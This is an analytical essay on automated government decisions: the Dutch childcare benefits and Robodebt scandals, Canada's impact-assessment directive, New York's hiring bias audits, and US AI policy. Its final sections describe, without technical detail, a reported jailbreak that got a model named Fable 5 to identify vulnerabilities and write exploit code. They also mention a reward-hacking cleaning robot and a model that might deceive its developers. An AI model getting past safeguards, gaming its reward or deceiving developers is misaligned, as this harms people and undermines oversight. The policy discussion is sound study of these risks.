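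From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. People with two nationalities counted as Dutch if one of the two was Dutch. A foreign parent with some other risk factors was therefore more likely to face a check than a Dutch parent with the same ones. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to take seriously because the minister had already accepted the regulator's findings and said it should never have happened.

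Nationality is relevant to the benefit because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive it. But the model's yes-or-no question did not distinguish lawful residents from anyone else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, a registered EU citizen or the holder of a valid residence permit. The tax authority had added nationality to the model because of findings from earlier inspections. If inspectors had been checking foreigners more closely, they would have found more of foreigners' mistakes, and the model would have learned to select more foreigners for inspection.

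Officials also discriminated without the model, through manual database searches. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they pulled the data of every Ghanaian applicant, 6,074 people. They did the same with 363 Bulgarians.

The regulator fined the minister 2.75 million euros in November 2021 for these uses of nationality and for keeping records of second nationalities that the tax authority did not need. In 2022 it imposed another fine, of 3.7 million euros, over a separate blacklist on which the tax administration had recorded fraud signals and other information about at least 244,000 people. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they probably affected mostly reputations.

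### How a small error cost a whole benefit

The tax authority could take back everything it had paid if the childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parent paid their own share late or not in full.

Suppose a single mother has childcare costs of 15,000 euros in a year. The state covers 90%, or 13,500 euros. She should pay the other 1,500 but manages only 1,300. A proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit on the 14,800 euros actually paid, and she would return 180 euros. Under the rule the tax authority applied, she owed the full 13,500 euros, 75 times as much. A wealthy family that made the same mistake would have owed about 5,000 euros, because it had received a smaller benefit.

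A second rule made this worse. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the tax authority assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her pay in instalments. The first rule turned small mistakes into large debts, so it easily pushed parents over this limit. Amnesty International describes evictions, bankruptcies and broken marriages among the results. The tax authority also had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to keep pursuing them.

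Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the Dutch benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

### Compensation in the Netherlands

Every parent recognised as a victim gets at least 30,000 euros. By the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed nearly all of the roughly 69,000 parents who had applied. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum, and the average was about 40,400 euros, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Payments totalled more than 1.7 billion euros, which implies around 42,000 recognised victims.

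That number may be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the compensation back.

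Parents who lost more than the standard sum can claim further damages. Four in five of them choose the foundation SGH, which completes about 300 cases a month. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that SGH would need to complete at least 675 a month for the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027 to remain achievable. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal help (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

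The children's cases are further behind. Child protection services removed some children from affected families, and the government promised to review all of their files, but *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported in September that the review was not going ahead for now. On 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. A week later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other courts follow it, the state could owe much more compensation.

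### What a law about AI would have caught

| Cause of harm | Country | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading income evenly over a period | Australia | No |
| Treating an unexplained difference as a debt | Australia | No |
| Scoring applications for risk | Netherlands | Yes |
| Searching databases by nationality | Netherlands | No |
| Reclaiming the whole benefit for a small fault | Netherlands | No |
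| Presuming gross negligence above €3,000 | Netherlands | No |

A law limited to machine learning would not have covered Robodebt, and neither would Estonia's definition of a kratt, which left out traditional software. Robodebt might have fallen under the loose definition that Chatham House criticised, technology that does tasks ordinarily requiring human intelligence, because clerks normally assess benefits. The department's lawyers could still have argued that dividing income by 26 does not require intelligence.

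In the Netherlands such a law would have applied to the risk model, and a decent test for bias would have found the citizenship factor. That would have been worthwhile in itself, but it would not have prevented most of the ruin. The model selected 100 applications a month, so it can have selected only about 8,400 from 2013 to the end of 2019, and a little over 3,000 while it used citizenship. Even if NRC's sources are right and only about 22,000 of the recognised parents were real victims, officials must have found most of them some other way. Amnesty International, whose whole report is about the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal.

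If the tax authority had picked its 100 applications by lottery, foreign parents would have had the same chance of a check as everyone else, but a selected mother who was 200 euros short would still have owed 13,500 euros. If it had kept the biased model but recovered money in proportion to the mistake, she would have had an unfair check and a bill for 180 euros. So the recovery rule was mostly to blame for the size of the debts, and the model for some of the unfairness in who got them.

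The causes of both scandals mostly had little to do with AI policy, but automation affected their scale, especially in Australia. A department that had to pay a clerk to work through each file could hardly have pursued 433,000 people in a little over four years. A law can deal with this by covering automated decisions regardless of technique, as the Royal Commission's proposed monitoring body would have done. One of Amnesty's main proposals was to ban self-learning algorithms from important public decisions, which would not have affected Robodebt. Another was to require binding impact assessments for all algorithmic systems, and Canada had already adopted its own version of these.

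### Which ordinary safeguards would have worked

Requiring independent lawyers to confirm a scheme's legality before it starts would have stopped Robodebt in 2015, since the government's own lawyers had already found the problem. Parliament might then have legalised averaging, and the debts would have been lawful but still wrong. In the Netherlands, the same check would have caught the tax authority's use of nationality, which had no lawful ground. The all-or-nothing recovery would probably have passed, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted it as lawful until October 2019.

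Human checking would have helped more in Australia. An official who opened the woman's file could have asked her employer when she had worked there, which would have cleared the debt. But such checks take time, and the scheme presumably looked so profitable because it left them to the people it accused. The Dutch system's human check failed because the officials did not know what had made an application suspicious, their employer needed the money, and the rules told them to reclaim everything once they found a fault. The Dutch privacy regulator is still working on this problem, and in August 2025 it asked the tax administration to plan a test of its selection tools against the EU's limits on fully automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

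Both governments also reversed the burden of proof. Australians had to disprove a debt, and Dutch parents had to supply missing evidence while officials refused to tell them what was missing. If the Australian government had been required to prove its claims, Robodebt would have failed, because a yearly income total cannot show what someone earned in March. Under the same requirement, the Dutch tax authority would have had to drop many accusations of fraud and its automatic finding of gross negligence. But it could often have proved that a signature was missing, which was enough under its rule to take the whole benefit.

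People in both countries could appeal, but appeals failed to stop the harm, for different reasons. Australians who appealed often won, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept sending the same letter to others. The department needed a legal duty to suspend the method, or at least defend it in a higher court, once the tribunal had rejected it. Dutch parents who appealed against the recovery rule generally lost because the judges agreed with the tax authority. They needed a law limiting repayment to the amount overpaid because of the mistake.

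## Two rules for automated decisions: Canada's directive and New York City's hiring law

Canada's federal government adopted rules for software that makes official decisions while Robodebt was still running. Jane Philpott, the minister for digital government, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments run themselves. In 2021, New York City adopted Local Law 144, which regulates software that screens people for jobs and promotions.

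Both rules cover bounded systems and require whoever uses one to publish an assessment first. But Canada was instructing its own departments, while New York was mostly regulating private employers, many of which decided the law did not apply to them.

### Who has to follow Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about someone, or to make a related assessment. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects a person's rights, privileges or interests.

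The directive's definition covers systems whatever technique they use, including rules-based systems and regression as well as neural networks, so Robodebt's averaging would have counted. It also covers software that only assists an official's judgement, which would include the Dutch risk model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of the decisions covered: granting a benefit, letting someone into Canada, hiring a public servant, authorising a drug, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The safeguards protect federal employees and people outside Canada as well as Canadians.

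The Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner answer to Parliament and follow the directive only if they agree to. Systems in a test environment are exempt.

The directive's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover the private sector. If a department used a model to refuse benefits and a bank used the same model to refuse loans, only the department would have to assess it. The Treasury Board can instruct departments without a new law, which probably explains how Canada acted so early, but it has no such authority over banks.

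### How answers become an impact level

The department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase. It must do so again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built, and then publish the final result. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it.

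Suppose a department pays grants to disabled people who need to adapt their homes, and wants to let a model trained on past decisions approve or refuse applications. The maximum scores in this table are real and the department's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum score | Grant system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 |
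| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 97 |

The grant system scores 97 out of 169, or 57%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26–50%, Level III covers 51–75%, and Level IV (very high) covers scores above 75%.

Mitigation can lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points can deduct 15% from the system's risk score. The grant system gets no deduction with 61 points (79%), but with 62 (just over 80%) its risk score falls from 97 to about 82, or 49% of the maximum, and it drops to Level II.

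The next table shows the main differences between the levels in the directive's 2023 text, which the Secretariat has since revised.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
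| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of having experts review it. Explanations also become more personal as the level rises. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at Levels III and IV it must include an explanation whenever it refuses someone a benefit.

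For the grant system, that one mitigation point decides whether a human must make the final decision. Rewarding departments that take precautions has some merit, and the Dutch scandal showed that an official who checks a case may not protect anyone. But a disabled applicant could lose the right to a human decision because the department documented its consultations a little better.

A worse problem is that, under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation, where nobody should get credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but it means a department can lower its risk score by knowing less. If the grant department had not looked into its data and lost 13 risk points as a result, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any extra mitigation.

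Some duties apply at every level. Departments have to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards, consult their lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how to challenge a decision. If a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outsiders do so.

### A Level I system, and a growing questionnaire

Most of these protections don't apply at the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that helps manage a benefits workload. The system scored 30 points under an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I, so the department needed no outside review and did not have to notify anyone. The process prioritizes active claims, and officers recalculate a file if the client asks about it, but a client who doesn't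 know about the system has less reason to ask.

Still, an outsider can read that assessment and disagree with it. The directive is weaker on enforcement. The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can apply whatever measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act.

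The directive provides for a review every two years. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* set out the timetable for the fourth review, with consultations until January 2025 and publication planned for late that spring. Departments must now approve their published assessments on a regular schedule, whereas the 2023 text required them only to review and update them. The assessment questionnaire, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has also grown, from 85 questions in 2024 (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) to 106 today.

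The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the scoring method has also changed over time, and that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. A directive is easier to revise than a law, and the government has used that flexibility. But changes to the scoring method make scores from different years hard to compare, so a fall in the average score would not show that departments were building safer systems.

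### How New York measures bias

New York's law took effect on 5 July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

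The main number in an audit is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in this example, with a ratio of 0.70, would fall short. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination.

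Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not have to test for age or disability bias, which the claims against Workday allege.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In one of the agency's examples, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically reasonable but means that the smallest minorities often get no result.

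Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide how many to interview. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 80 of them are men, then 8% of men and 2% of women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit doesn't include it.

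In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the first 16 months of New York City's hiring law, published by 31 organisations. In 83% of the audits, data on some applicants' sex or race was missing, usually with no way to tell how much this mattered.

They calculated the most extreme results that the missing people could produce. In the agency's example, which leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

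Under the extreme assumption, which Gerchick and her co-authors acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.80. If the missing people resembled the known ones in sex and race, 28% could still be below 0.80.

A few audits used test data instead of real applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too little data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show whether the tool discriminates.

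### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The original proposal for New York City's hiring law was meant to cover most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final law is narrower. It covers tools that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023).

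The agency's rule says that a tool does this in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The law would apply to a supermarket chain that bases its hiring decisions 34% on a software ranking, 33% on an interview and 33% on work experience. If the chain changed the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law would no longer apply, although the chain would reject nearly the same people. Another chain could use the identical software and be covered. Applicants cannot tell which chain is covered, because neither has to publish its weights.

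The rule also requires that a computer at least partly chose the inputs and how much each one counts, so the law does not cover a points formula that a manager wrote by hand.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined how employers used this freedom. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

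The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover their tool, or might have sent their notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

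The researchers emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This was legal, and could be good for New York applicants if the tools were biased.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

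The published results are therefore probably better than typical. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.80, while Gerchick's team found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. These findings are mostly consistent, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would include at least one.

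### What the city did about it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints. An applicant who never received a notice was unlikely to know there was anything to complain about, and those who did know had trouble reaching the agency. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested the complaint system in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

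The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their audits online. The agency therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not use this review to catch employers that had published nothing.

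Sources disagree on whether the agency could have done more. Wright's team wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it may do so and rarely does. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed a lack of resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to find out why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, the two steps that would probably have helped most.

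Limited resources are a weaker excuse now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine presented an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start, but his agency has also taken on personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

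### "Assist" and "substantially assist"

The two definitions differ by little more than the word "substantially". Canada's covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, and New York's covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" it. A Canadian department with a minor tool can be rated Level I and have few duties, but it still has to publish its reasoning, while a New York employer that considers its tool minor has no duties and publishes nothing.

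New York's precise scope did make hiring software easier to scrutinize. Before 2023, employers did not have to publish bias figures for it, and now researchers can compare more than a hundred audits and show where the method fails. The impact ratio is simple enough for an auditor to calculate without a theory of what AI is. Canada's broader questions about rights, dignity and reversibility cannot produce a number that an outsider could check.

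However, a precise measurement is of little use if the people being measured can choose whether to take part. The city could fix much of this problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short public statement naming the software and explaining why the law does or does not apply. The agency could then investigate false statements. Canada's directive already works roughly like this, though a department has less to lose by being honest because it does not face a lawsuit over a number in its questionnaire.

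Canada also has an advantage as a buyer, because it can refuse software that it isn't allowed to test. New York employers usually rent their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can see the training data or how the software works internally. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over software developers based elsewhere, so the duties fall on employers, even though they know the least about the model.

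The difference in wording matters more with general-purpose models. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to write a paragraph about each applicant, the result may not be a "simplified output" under New York's rule, which is aimed at scores, tags, rankings and recommendations. The recruiter could reject people based on those paragraphs, and the employer could argue that no audit was necessary. A Canadian official who used the same chatbot to assess benefit claims would find it harder to argue that it did not assist the decision.

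## The United States government: superintelligence set aside in 2016, frontier models restricted in 2026

New York's hiring law fits chatbots badly because its drafters had scores and rankings in mind. The US federal government considered much more general machines as early as 2016, but decided they were too far off to shape its policy. Less than ten years later, it forced a company to withdraw two general-purpose models three days after their release, probably under an export law.

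### The argument for setting superintelligence aside

In 2016 the Obama White House held public workshops on AI and collected 161 written comments. That October it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments.

The council divided AI into narrow and general. Narrow AI dealt with particular applications such as translation, strategic games, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI was a "notional" future system, at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two. Researchers had tried for decades to expand narrow systems into general ones but had made little headway, because each application seemed to need its own methods.

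The council therefore agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before October 2036. They had some reason to doubt optimistic forecasts, given the record of earlier ones. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI within the following 20 years.

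But the council's forecast that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 did not fit its own evidence very well. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. It described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, and cited a study in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This is a good reason to distrust the survey, but it applies equally to the council's forecast.

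The council also considered the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, until people can no longer understand or control the machines. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The argument went as follows:

1. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fear is justified.
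2. The best way to build capacity for speculative risks is to deal with the milder ones that already exist, such as those to security, privacy and safety.
3. Meanwhile, the government should invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. Harmful superintelligence deserves some attention, but should not be the main driver of policy.

An example that the council borrowed from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper from the same year, illustrates the second step. If engineers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. This fault is a nuisance in a kitchen but could be disastrous in a power station, so researchers who solve it for the robot may learn something useful about more dangerous systems. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the White House workshops and now runs Anthropic, the company that had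 to withdraw its models in 2026.

The council also wanted early warning, so it recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was near. Researchers had suggested three kinds: a single system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, a single method that replaces several, and progress on specific problems such as transfer learning. Transfer learning would let a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish use that knowledge to write poetry in Russian. The council warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow.

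### How people replied in 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, called the result "very promising". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* emphasised the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. For MIRI, this was progress, even though the council did not want concerns about superintelligence to drive policy.

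MIRI also published extracts from the comments sent to the White House, many of which argued against worrying about superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce argued that people who fear rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. This objection is weak because the cleaning robot doesn't need to be sentient to switch off its vision.

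Andrew Critch of MIRI criticised AI researchers for often building something just to see what would happen, and he thought they should not develop a superintelligent machine that way. This is a problem for the first step of the council's argument, because a government can learn by trial and error to regulate cleaning robots, where a failure breaks a vase, and still be unprepared for a system whose first serious failure is catastrophic.

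Bill Hibbard, who had published a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, was much less pleased than MIRI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he objected to the council's remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He said a better comparison was the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence.

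Hibbard's proposals were more useful than his suspicion. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI around the world, as it does with nuclear and biological weapons. An agency worried only about biased sentencing software would not need that worldwide detection, so the second proposal is a counterexample to the claim that fears about narrow systems and fears about superintelligence call for almost the same policies.

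### A memo for narrow AI only

In November 2020, the Trump administration restricted its AI guidance for agencies to narrow AI, which it defined as software that learns from data to do specialised tasks. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, gave the guidance in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), a memo also known as M-21-06, which covered AI built and used outside the federal government. The law he cited for a definition of AI was broader and included systems designed to think or act like a human. The memo's focus was already becoming dated, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple code, a few months earlier.

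Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". He told them to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. If the system reduced risk, the rules should presumably allow it.

This is a sensible test for a tool that scores loan applications, since a bank can compare it with its loan officers. But an average error rate may not show whether mistakes are scattered, like a careless clerk's, or whether one mistake is repeated, as when Robodebt applied the same error to hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison also gives little guidance on a system that can do things no person or program could do before.

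The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, criticised the memo for playing down the harm AI was already doing. The criticism seems mostly fair, because the memo set general AI aside without offering much protection against narrow AI. Vought listed discrimination, privacy and safety among the things agencies should consider, and he allowed narrowly tailored rules for specific risks. But he also suggested waivers, pilot programmes and voluntary standards as alternatives to regulation, and reminded agencies that AI might discriminate less than people do.

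### A reporting duty that lasted under 15 months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both kinds of AI. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists measures on privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. The order also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model.

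Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. He called the duty to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices", according to Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute think tank. The AI Action Plan released that summer did not mention AGI.

The administration did keep some rules for bounded systems in its own agencies. In April 2025 the budget office issued requirements for "high-impact" uses, where AI is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. Like Canada's directive, the rules did not apply to private companies.

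Congress paid some attention to AGI in the defence authorisation act passed in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. Such a committee can help the armed forces plan, but it has no power over what a company releases.

In the same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws he considered burdensome. DWT (2025), a law firm, expected the states to challenge any concrete steps. So the federal government had dropped its own reporting duty and was also discouraging states from writing their own rules.

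### A voluntary system for dangerous hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to a small group of technology, financial and security organisations, so they could repair their systems first. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove that such models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the White House chief of staff had backed away from the proposal by that evening.

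Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on these measures authorised mandatory licensing.

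*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the test a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. That seems right for hacking, where a compute threshold could miss a small but dangerous model. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developers, might pass the test easily.

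### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was released to the public, with filters to block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards.

Three days later, the company received a government letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees and those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

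The concern came from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in tests, and that every model the company tried, including several much older ones, could write the same code. If so, the recall deprived attackers of very little capability. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its letter or its reasons.

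The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip firms about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cover every foreigner.

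Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. Suppose a French hospital was using Fable 5 to look for holes in its own network, while a criminal who is a US citizen was using it to attack another hospital. The directive covered only the French hospital. Both would have lost access, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users the directive covered.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

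Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, AEI reports. Judged by those terms, the improvised response worked quickly. Anthropic badly needed its product back, and the government got a stronger filter and a say over models that did not exist yet.

A week before the recall, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could switch off AI that US forces depend on. The government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

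The government had people who could test a model. Anthropic says officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But the government had no rule for deciding which findings should stop a release. Without one, as AEI argues, a government cannot tell a new danger from an old vulnerability in a more powerful model.

Anthropic has since proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, because older models could do the same thing. The proposal is a reasonable start, but Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a government that adopted it unchanged would let AI companies decide when to recall their own products.

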